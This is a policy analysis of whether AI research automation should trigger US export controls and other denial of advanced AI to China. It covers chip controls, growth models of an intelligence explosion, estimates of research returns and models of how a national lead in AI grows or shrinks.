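# AI Research Automation as a Trigger for Denying Advanced AI to Rival States

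## Denial strategy and the case for tying it to AI research automation

In AI policy, denial is a national strategy of withholding chips, computing access, models or know-how from a rival to slow its AI development. The opposite strategy, diffusion, is to sell or share AI technology widely to gain revenue, influence and adoption. The United States pursues both, often at the same time and towards different countries, and it most wants to slow China. The debate has changed during 2026 because of AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do AI research and development work that people used to do. Some strategists think that once automation speeds up progress enough, the leading country's advantage will compound, and that it should then withhold AI from rivals, however strong the case for selling it was before.

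### The tools of denial

Chip export controls bar companies from selling the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to a rival's firms, or require a government licence for each sale. Limits on renting computing power abroad stop those firms from getting around the controls by paying to use chips in another country's data centre. Protecting model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and research secrets keeps a rival from stealing what it would otherwise need the chips to produce. A government can also withhold finished models. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration placed export controls on the latest models from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, and that Anthropic closed all public access to them.

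American chip controls date from 2022. According to a Brookings commentary, *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), *Chip War* author Chris Miller traces them to the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Washington tightened the controls in 2023 and January 2025, but in December 2025 President Trump agreed to license sales to China of the H200, a strong but not top-end chip from Nvidia, the largest AI chipmaker. These sales may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, and the U.S. government takes 25% of the price.

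Renting American chips remained legal for longer than buying them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May 2026, cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. They could do this because the law covered chip sales but not remote access. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, reports that a November 2026 rule closed that loophole and added licence requirements for five countries through which chips often leak.

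### From writing code to full recursive self-improvement

AI research can be automated to different degrees. At the lowest level, AI writes code that a researcher has asked for. This is already routine. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that models now write most of the code at major AI companies, a change he dates to the past four years. At the next level, AI runs experiments, which means setting up a training run, monitoring it and interpreting the result. At a higher level still, AI chooses research directions and decides which ideas get scarce computing power. As long as people make those decisions, their judgement can limit the pace of research, however fast AI writes code.

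Automating AI research may lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. The process is partial while people do some of the work and full when no human work is needed. Rhodium Group treats it as a spectrum and judges that the full version is not yet possible "but may be nearing".

People in this debate use "recursive self-improvement" for different points on that spectrum, and some of their disagreement is only verbal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, applied the term to something already starting to happen across the industry. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Treasury official, reserved it for systems that improve and replace themselves independently (Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, uses it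 more modestly than either. At a technology summit in September 2026, he described it as a set of reasonable engineering ideas, including reinforcement learning, synthetic training data and letting a model accumulate skills, as Long Yue (2026) reported for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. One person can therefore say that recursive self-improvement has begun and another that it has not, and both can be right. A policy that depends on the term has to specify which degree of self-improvement counts.

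### The argument in steps

Strategists usually make the case for a trigger in pieces. The full argument has five steps, four of which are empirical claims, some easier to test than others.

1. AI speeds up AI research. This is empirical, and researchers can try to measure it now. Amodei wrote that since roughly the summer of 2026 AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.
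2. The leader gains most from the speedup. This is empirical too, and less obvious. Anthropic gives computing power as the reason: a laboratory with more chips runs more experiments and so finds more improvements, and the effect strengthens as AI models do more of the research themselves. Yet the same paper complains that Chinese laboratories use American models to speed up their own research. To that extent the leader's speedup leaks.
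3. The lead therefore grows. Whether it does is an empirical matter of two rates, the extra speed of the leader and the speed at which followers close the gap by copying, theft, hiring or rediscovery. Evidence about the leader alone cannot settle it.
4. A follower that acts too late cannot recover. This is an empirical forecast, and nobody can confirm it until it has come true. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems in the US government, discuss the idea in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They treat it as the limiting case of a world where catching up is hard, and decline to assume it as a baseline.
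5. From that point on, denial is worth its cost. This is a judgement. It sets lost sales, Chinese retaliation and the risk of conflict against the value of staying ahead. It also contains an empirical premise that is easy to miss, namely that denial still works if it starts that late.

That premise matters because a chip sold the year before the trigger still works the year after. Someone confident in the first four steps has little reason to wait for a trigger and would deny chips today, which is roughly Amodei's position. Huang's is roughly that of someone who rejects those steps and would never deny chips.

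### A closing window, or ordinary progress

Anthropic holds that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028 if they act now, up from at least several months in May 2026, but that the opportunity may not last. The lead would grow through the loop described above, in which "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" and eventually gives the leader better models that rivals struggle to match. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026), Amodei says that selling such chips to China is "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

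Since September 2026 this position has had a second motive. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the argument: Amodei now wants American companies to slow down for safety, but only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows. A longer lead would leave more time for caution, so slowing down at home depends on denial. In his essay, Amodei therefore urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of Chinese hands and to act against smuggling and remote access, as *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) combined "holding the line on export controls" with a proposal for domestic speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

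Huang wants AI developed "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. He puts the risk that it ends the world by 2030 at zero, though Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, notes that he made a softer remark a few weeks earlier. At the September summit, by Long's account, Huang complained that people were using the phrase "recursive self-improvement" as a weapon to suggest a technology spiralling out of control. He argued that a company can use the technique internally and must still test a product before releasing it. This responds to the fear of losing control but doesn't address the strategic claim, because recursive self-improvement could widen a lead even if engineers controlled it perfectly.

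Huang objects to denial itself on market grounds. He told CNN in 2025, "We want the American tech stack to be the global standard," and added that half of the world's AI developers are in China (The Nightly's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang brushes off US fears*). He argues that controls drive those developers to Huawei, the Chinese electronics group that also makes AI chips. By May 2026, he said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei (eWeek's *Jensen Huang*, 2026) and that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and exporting to the rest of the world (Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*). Huang does not reject every control. He told reporters in June that national security comes first, but that a government has to be "very specific about the risk" before it writes export rules (Fortune).

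Amodei's answer to the market argument is that binding other countries into American supply chains may make sense for telecoms equipment, but AI is too powerful to treat the same way, Analytics India Magazine reported in January 2026. Anthropic adds that Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before the controls existed, and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These points are compatible with Huang's facts, because Huawei can have a record year and still be very far behind Nvidia in total output.

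The two sides disagree about whether China would build its own chips more slowly if it could buy American ones. The evidence gives Huang's position little support. When Washington reopened H200 sales, China set its own conditions and limits on the imports to keep up its push for self-reliance, according to Brookings, which favours the sales. If Beijing pursues self-reliance either way, controls cannot be its main cause, though they may still speed it up by sending customers to Huawei.

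Each side also stands to gain from its own advice. Nvidia sells the chips, and Anthropic competes with the laboratories that would go without them. Critics also say that Anthropic asserts more than it shows. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence". Bauschard asks what the lead is supposed to be in, since one country may have the best model while another uses more AI in its factories. Bauschard also warns that if Beijing believes an American advantage is about to become permanent, it may act first, against Taiwan or against the American AI effort. Announcing a trigger would add to this danger, because Beijing would know when to act.

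### The conditional positions

A trigger is most useful to people who think that whether to deny rivals advanced AI depends on facts not yet known. Sullivan and Feldman build their essay around three such uncertainties: whether AI progress accelerates towards superintelligence (AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself) or levels off for a while, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Together these give eight possible worlds. Their advice on export controls for the four worlds where China races is as follows.

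| AI progress | Catching up | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Towards superintelligence | Hard | Tighten "to the limits of enforceability" |
| Towards superintelligence | Easy | Essentially useless if China has its own chips and software; otherwise they buy time |
| Levels off | Hard | Still valuable, provided they do not hinder American sales elsewhere |
| Levels off | Easy | Less benefit; in extreme cases they harm the contest for foreign markets |

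A Brookings article uses the same framework but reaches the opposite policy conclusion. It grants that a blockade "might have made sense" if superintelligence were close and only the best American chips could reach it. But it argues that by February 2026 progress had stalled and leading models had become nearly interchangeable. It concludes that Trump was right to loosen chip controls, because strict ones would shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market for little strategic benefit.

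The Brookings article's factual premise is now out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The acceleration that Amodei describes came a few months later. A reader who accepted the article's reasoning in February could now use it to argue for tighter controls. But the article also questions whether controls work, noting that the Chinese company Zhipu had built a capable coding model entirely on domestic chips, and that objection does not depend on how near superintelligence is.

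The article mistakenly says that if superintelligence is achievable, the technology would be hard to imitate quickly. Sullivan and Feldman treat these as separate questions. As the table shows, controls keep their value when catching up is hard, even if progress levels off, but lose much of it when catching up is easy, even if progress accelerates. A trigger based only on how fast American AI is improving could therefore lead a government to tighten controls when they achieve little.

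### The parts of a trigger

A trigger consists of a measure, a threshold, and an action that the government takes when the measure crosses the threshold. For example, a government might measure the pace of progress at the leading American laboratory and cancel every licence for chip sales to China once that pace is double what it was two years before. Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to track the pace of progress at the frontier, how quickly others replicate new capabilities, and shifts in Chinese investment. They also want a plan ready for each of the eight worlds, but they do not name a threshold at which the government should switch from one plan to another.

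Each candidate measure can be judged by whether it tracks the feedback from AI to faster AI research and whether governments can observe it. AI could write nearly all of a laboratory's code while progress hardly sped up, if the constraint was computing power for experiments. Much of the best evidence is held inside private companies, and evidence about Chinese laboratories is even harder to get.

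The measure also has to give warning in time, which depends on how slowly government acts as well as how fast AI advances. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the US Commerce Department stalled for months over blacklisting Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, and acted only after a scandal broke in the press. Three months' notice would have been of little use in that case.

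## When AI-assisted research speeds itself up

A laboratory might get twice as much research done with AI, but this speedup compounds only if the better AI it builds adds more to the next round of research than rising difficulty takes away. Economists have a simple model for weighing these two effects. Much of the debate over a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI-driven research would compress years of progress into months, is about what numbers to put into that model.

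Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, introduces the idea with a toy example. One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, two researchers finish the first in three months and four researchers finish the second in four and a half. Progress continues, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the last.

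If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, two researchers write the three papers they need in a month and a half. Later doublings come even sooner, and efficiency in the toy example becomes infinite after eight months, though physical limits would stop the growth long before that. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only when the work needed for a doubling grows more slowly than the workforce, which doubles each time.

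### The model and its threshold

The general version uses three quantities. S is software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a laboratory gets from a given amount of computing power. It rises through algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that give the same AI performance for less computing power. L is research labour, human or AI. C is research compute, the computing power that a laboratory spends on experiments and on running AI researchers rather than on serving customers. Labour and compute combine into research effort, E:

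E = L^a × C^(1−a)

The exponent a lies between 0 and 1 and gives the weight of labour. If a is 0.7, then 1% more labour adds about 0.7% to effort, and 1% more compute adds about 0.3%. Effort then produces progress:

growth rate of S = k × E^λ × S^(−β)

Here k is a scaling constant. The exponent λ describes how strongly the pace of progress responds to effort, and it falls below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate from a given amount of effort.

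Diminishing returns of this kind are normal. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a group that includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, gives computer hardware, agriculture and drug development as examples of fields where keeping progress at the same rate has taken more and more researchers. Human research compensates by hiring, and the question is whether AI research could compensate by improving the AI.

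Let AI do all the labour, then. The number of AI researchers that a laboratory can run on given chips rises in proportion to software efficiency, so L is proportional to S. Hold C fixed. Effort then rises as S^a, and substituting this into the second equation gives:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(aλ) × S^(−β) = S^(aλ−β)

If aλ exceeds β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If they are equal, growth is steady and exponential. If aλ is smaller, growth slows but never stops.

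Published work often leaves compute out by setting a to 1. The condition is then λ > β, which people usually write as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the return to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. With compute included, the condition becomes r > 1/a, which can be much harder to meet.

### Two laboratories with the same speed today

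Two hypothetical, fully automated laboratories each have β = 1 and a fixed stock of chips, and in both the first doubling of S takes four months. In the first laboratory, aλ is 1.2, so the growth rate of S is proportional to S^0.2 and each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. In the second, aλ is 0.7, so the growth rate is proportional to S^(−0.3) and each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last.

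| | aλ = 1.2 | aλ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| Second doubling | 3.5 months | 4.9 months |
| Third doubling | 3.0 months | 6.1 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.1 months | 26 months |
| All ten, a gain of about 1,000 times | 23 months | 121 months |

If software efficiency took eight months to double before automation, an inspector who visited on the first day would measure an overall speedup of two at both laboratories. The overall speedup is the factor by which AI raises the overall pace of AI progress, after accounting for limits such as computing power. The pace at any time depends on k and the current levels of S and C, while the threshold depends only on the exponents. A trigger set at a speedup of two would therefore fire for both laboratories, although one is about to speed up and the other is about to slow down.

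Several readings over time would separate them, but the readings would have to be precise, because the second doubling in the accelerating laboratory is only half a month shorter than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by an economist at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists recent estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves across the whole of AI development. One estimate is 3.5 times a year and another is ten times a year, or doubling times of about 6.6 and 3.6 months. These outside estimates differ by about three months, far more than the half-month change a trigger would have to detect. Someone who applied one method consistently inside a laboratory could do better, provided they also corrected for any chips the laboratory had added between readings.

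### Partial automation and growing compute

People still do part of the research at every leading laboratory, so labour does not yet rise in full proportion to S. If AI supplies a share m of labour's contribution, labour rises as S^m and the condition becomes maλ > β. In the laboratory where aλ is 1.2, m has to exceed 0.83. AI could do three-quarters of the work there and speed it up greatly, but the feedback would still be too weak to sustain itself. The final stage of automation would then matter more for compounding than all the automation before it.

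Even this can overstate the benefit of partial automation, because it assumes that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work, which it often can't. If an experiment needs both code and a human decision about what to test, the laboratory still has to wait for the decision, however quickly AI writes the code. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If people's tasks take up a tenth of the research time and cannot go any faster, then even infinitely fast AI on everything else speeds up the research at most tenfold.

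*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which tasks depend on each other in this way, and separates two ways that AI improves. Efficiency gains give more AI research input per unit of compute. Capability gains shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. When tasks depend strongly on each other, the human tasks soon limit how much extra copies of the same AI can speed up research, and only capability gains raise that limit. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it covers only one of the possible bottlenecks.

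AI may also help a lot with some parts of model building and hardly at all with others, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to produce "growth spurts". For example, if two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, AI that cut one's share to zero would only double overall efficiency. Further progress would then depend on the other process. During the spurt, the numbers would look just like the start of compounding. They suggest that AI will help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture.

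Growing compute has the opposite effect. Economists hold C fixed to isolate what software can do alone, but laboratories keep adding chips. The laboratory that slows down has a = 0.7, λ = 1 and β = 1. Before automation, if its staff and research compute both triple every year, its software efficiency also triples every year. After automation, the number of AI researchers grows with both the chips and the software. The growth rate of S then climbs until diminishing returns balance it, at 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, times the growth rate of compute. With compute still tripling every year, S would rise almost fortyfold a year. This laboratory falls below the threshold for acceleration on fixed chips, yet it gets a large speedup that lasts as long as its chip supply keeps growing. The fortyfold figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it extends the formula far beyond any pace researchers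 have observed, but the example shows that automation can still matter below the threshold.

Compute growth can become part of the feedback, because better AI brings in revenue and investment that buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that adds this economic loop to the software loop, and the sum can exceed the threshold even when neither loop does alone. They expect the economic loop to be slower. Improved software can go back into research almost at once, whereas new chips require factories and construction that usually take years, as Chan and colleagues note.

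### Estimates of the return to research

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. If both doubled equally often, r is about 1. Forethought's report collects estimates by field, several of them from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Algorithms in general improved by 28% a year while the American programming workforce grew by about 7%, which gives a rough estimate of 4.

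Eth and Davidson then adjust for improvements not counted in these figures. Better fine-tuning and tools might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities by another factor of two, for a best guess of about 1 to 4. Because all the historical progress took place while computing power was growing, Forethought lowers the guess to about 0.5 to 2 for a laboratory with fixed hardware. These adjustments are judgements, and they are as large as the differences they are meant to resolve.

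Epoch's own researchers are more sceptical of the data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used the number of papers published in a field as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are between 1.2 and 1.9. Only the range for language models, about 1.07 to 3.2, is entirely above 1. The other two ranges extend down to 0.73 and 0.38.

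Ho and Whitfill point out that counting papers in one field misses ideas that come from others. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, uses a kind of connection first developed in computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the work. As a check, they tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget after 2022. Putting their growth rates into the formula gives an r of about 0.96, just below 1, whereas the paper count put it above 1.

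Chan and colleagues average the more favourable, paper-based estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which imply that after full automation each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace would increase tenfold in about 17 months, and a year's progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. They assume that neither compute nor data limits progress.

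The timing also depends on more than r. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers produce progress more than twice as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they duplicate each other's work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cap λ at 1 for that reason. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged, but the tenfold increase then takes about 32 months instead of 17. Two forecasters who agree on r and expect progress to accelerate can therefore still differ by more than a year on how much warning there would be.

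Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a slightly better model must raise research productivity for the loop to sustain itself, even without full automation. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. They take the return to research as 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and find that each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive over the period of that 16-point rise, which would be a gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is too high, and conclude that the loop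 has so far been too weak to sustain itself, though it is getting stronger.

Their conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, the highest estimate they list, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7% and the conclusion reverses. But research inputs have probably also grown faster lately, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its internal coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Without figures for what laboratories spend on staff, experiments and AI researchers, outsiders can't tell which correction is larger.

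### Whether compute is a bottleneck

Ho and Whitfill show how much counting compute as an input can change the answer. Firms that minimise costs tend to spend on each input in proportion to what it adds, so economists often estimate an input's exponent from its share of the budget. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of research spending at leading laboratories, and use two-thirds. That gives a = 1/3, so r has to exceed 3 instead of 1. None of their central estimates of r exceeds 3, and only the very top of the range for language models does.

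Even so, the formula for E lets labour replace compute without limit, though each further unit of compute takes more labour to replace. How well labour can actually replace compute depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in a firm's ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. In the formula, σ is exactly 1. If σ is above 1, abundant AI labour can eventually stand in for compute, a drops out, and the condition is r > 1 again. If σ is below 1, adding labour cannot raise effort past a certain limit. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find (β < 0). Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed human staff could then set off an explosion without any AI.

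Epoch AI argued in an earlier post that σ is probably below 1, citing an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. It concluded that a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson addressed this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculated the ceiling that different values of σ imply if compute stays fixed, AI labour becomes unlimited and the two inputs carry equal weight.

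| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Fastest possible software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | no ceiling |

Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten times is implausible. Unlimited AI labour could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and tune every step of the process, most of which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. He also notes that the economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while full automation would change it by orders of magnitude. The estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that raising a whole staff to the level of its best member would speed up progress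 sixfold. The sample is small, but manufacturing data don't measure this effect.

His most far-reaching reply is that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given kind. Both inputs then grow with S, so effort rises in proportion to S whatever the values of a and σ. The condition goes back to r > 1, which would remove most of the compute objection if he is right.

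This holds only if small experiments are informative enough. Whitfill and Wu observe that better algorithms do not increase the number of experiments researchers can run near the size of the largest training runs, because they raise the effective computing power of both equally. If researchers need experiments at that size, a fixed supply of chips limits them to a fixed number. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips over the past ten years, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has already fallen sharply without slowing algorithmic progress. Researchers can also learn a good deal from small runs. Forethought's first report mentions that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

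Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research directly. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. With compute itself as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they used near-frontier experiments instead. The theory does not allow a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The same data therefore support both sides of the debate, depending on whether the input is compute or near-frontier experiments.

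The data gave little basis for choosing between them. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every firm in every year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of frontier experiments never changed. A later Epoch estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, puts experiments at 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs at 10%. That ratio is nine to one instead of one to three, although the two sources may define research and training differently. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true one had stayed constant, but only the laboratories know whether it did.

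Other evidence partly supports the sceptics. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study estimating that pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. If past improvements worked mainly because computing power kept growing, the historical estimates of r are too high for a laboratory with fixed chips. Cunningham and colleagues also raise an explanation less damaging to those estimates. Laboratories may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they were scaling up, and with fixed chips they would look for different ones.

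Training time could also slow research. Large training runs can take three months or more, however many AI researchers are available. Forethought's first report suggests spending part of each efficiency gain on shorter runs. A thirtyfold gain, for instance, could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for training a more powerful model. Long runs would delay an explosion more than prevent it, but a delay of months is significant when the whole acceleration might take a year or two.

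Both sides express uncertainty. Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year. Chan and colleagues say the evidence on compute is mixed.

### Why more data may not end the dispute

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the automation of AI research with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off while people still outperformed AI in some important areas. *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's report on the workshop (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026), traces much of the disagreement to different views of how research works.

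They describe four such pictures. In the explosion, AI takes over more and more of the work and the gains compound. In the fizzle, AI also takes over more of the work, but each round of effort yields too little to keep the gains compounding. Under Amdahl's law, some tasks are hard to automate and hold back the rest. In the "expanding pie", AI may make research very fast, but researchers keep discovering that further progress needs a new kind of work that AI cannot do.

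Each group can reconcile its view with evidence that seems to count against it. At the time of the workshop, AI models were poor at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed bad software tools that would soon be fixed. A rise in the share of tasks that are automated is just as ambiguous. It may mean that AI will soon reach the remaining tasks, or that it has taken the ones that are easy to specify and check and is nearing the point where progress stalls. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data "may be insufficient to resolve conflicting perspectives", and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. They still want laboratories to disclose much more, because better indicators would narrow the disagreement even if they did not end it.

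The growth model explains why the two groups can fail to address each other's arguments. An explosion and a fizzle can have the same level of automation and the same speedup for a while because they differ in the exponents, so watching automation spread provides little evidence about which exponents are right. Ho and Whitfill recommend deliberately changing the inputs, which would provide more. They would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to measure the effect on what they discover, and test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues offer a cheaper substitute, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both. The experiments would be harder to arrange. Ho and Whitfill warn that testing an algorithm at frontier scale takes as much computing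 power as a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

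## When faster research becomes a self-reinforcing national lead

A laboratory can pass the threshold for accelerating research while its country's lead shrinks. A national lead reinforces itself only if being ahead adds to the leader's progress faster than followers close the gap.

### A simple model of the gap

The model here is an illustration with invented numbers. G is the gap in capability between the leading country and its closest follower. The research speed that the leader gains per unit of extra capability is v. The catch-up rate, φ, is the share of the gap that the follower closes in a year by copying, theft, hiring or rediscovery. Then:

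rate of change of G = (v − φ) × G

The gap grows exponentially if v exceeds φ and shrinks exponentially if φ exceeds v. Suppose v is 0.5 and the leader is six months ahead, meaning the follower lacks six months of progress at today's pace.

| Catch-up rate (φ) | Gap now | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 months | 7.3 months | 9.0 months | 13.4 months |
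| 0.5 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 4.9 months | 4.0 months | 2.7 months |

The leader gains the same speed from its extra capability in all three rows, so a government that measured only v, however well, could not tell which row it was in.

If both countries had the same number of chips and relied on their own AI, v would be positive only where research met the condition for acceleration. Otherwise the more advanced laboratory would slow down relative to its follower because its problems would be harder. Acceleration therefore makes v positive, but the lead reinforces itself only if v exceeds φ.

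In reality the United States has far more chips, which give it some extra speed whatever the size of the gap. If that extra speed is a constant s, and φ is larger than v, the gap settles at s/(φ − v) instead of vanishing. With s at 3.5 months of extra progress a year and φ exceeding v by 0.5, the gap settles at seven months, and this lead can last for years without reinforcing itself.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a fuller model for the research organisation RAND. It tracks the gaps between two blocs in technology, AI adoption and hardware. The technology gap grows or shrinks at its own rate, which corresponds to v − φ. If that rate is −0.14 a year, the gap halves in about five years.

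In that model, a country's lead can grow even if the technology gap would shrink by itself, because wide use of AI produces experience that improves it, and better AI gets wider use. The lead grows if the product of the strengths of these two feedbacks exceeds the product of the rates at which the technology and usage gaps would close by themselves. For example, if both gaps would close at a rate of 0.2 a year and each feeds the other at 0.3, then 0.09 exceeds 0.04, and the lead eventually grows by about 10% a year. The leader's higher income can also pay for hardware that its rival cannot afford. A country could therefore gain a self-reinforcing economic lead without recursive self-improvement.

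In Sytsma's simulations, followers do much better if they respond while the gap is small, and responding helps least once an intelligence explosion is under way. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, that both blocs can deploy it reliably, and that feedback rates stay constant. Sytsma notes that if catch-up intensified as the gap widened, some runaway leads would level off at a very large size.

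### What a lag in months hides

Analysts usually report the gap between leader and follower as a lag, meaning how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's current best. The same lag represents a larger capability gap when both sides improve faster. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. A seven-month lag therefore equals 3.5 points at the slower pace and about 8 at the faster one.

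A lead can grow in capability while shrinking in calendar months. In the top row of the table, the gap reaches nine months' worth of progress at the original pace. If the frontier is by then moving twice as fast, the leader covers that distance in four and a half months. Measured in calendar months, the lead would have fallen from six to four and a half, although in capability it had grown by half. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a Chinese model released in July 2026 was fewer months behind than its predecessors, "but the months are denser now".

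A bigger gap in points does not prove that a lead is self-reinforcing either. Chinese laboratories also adopted reasoning models, and a follower that repeated each of the leader's steps seven months later would produce the same pattern.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind. Epoch AI gives an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in spring 2026. CAISI combined the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, using a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together.

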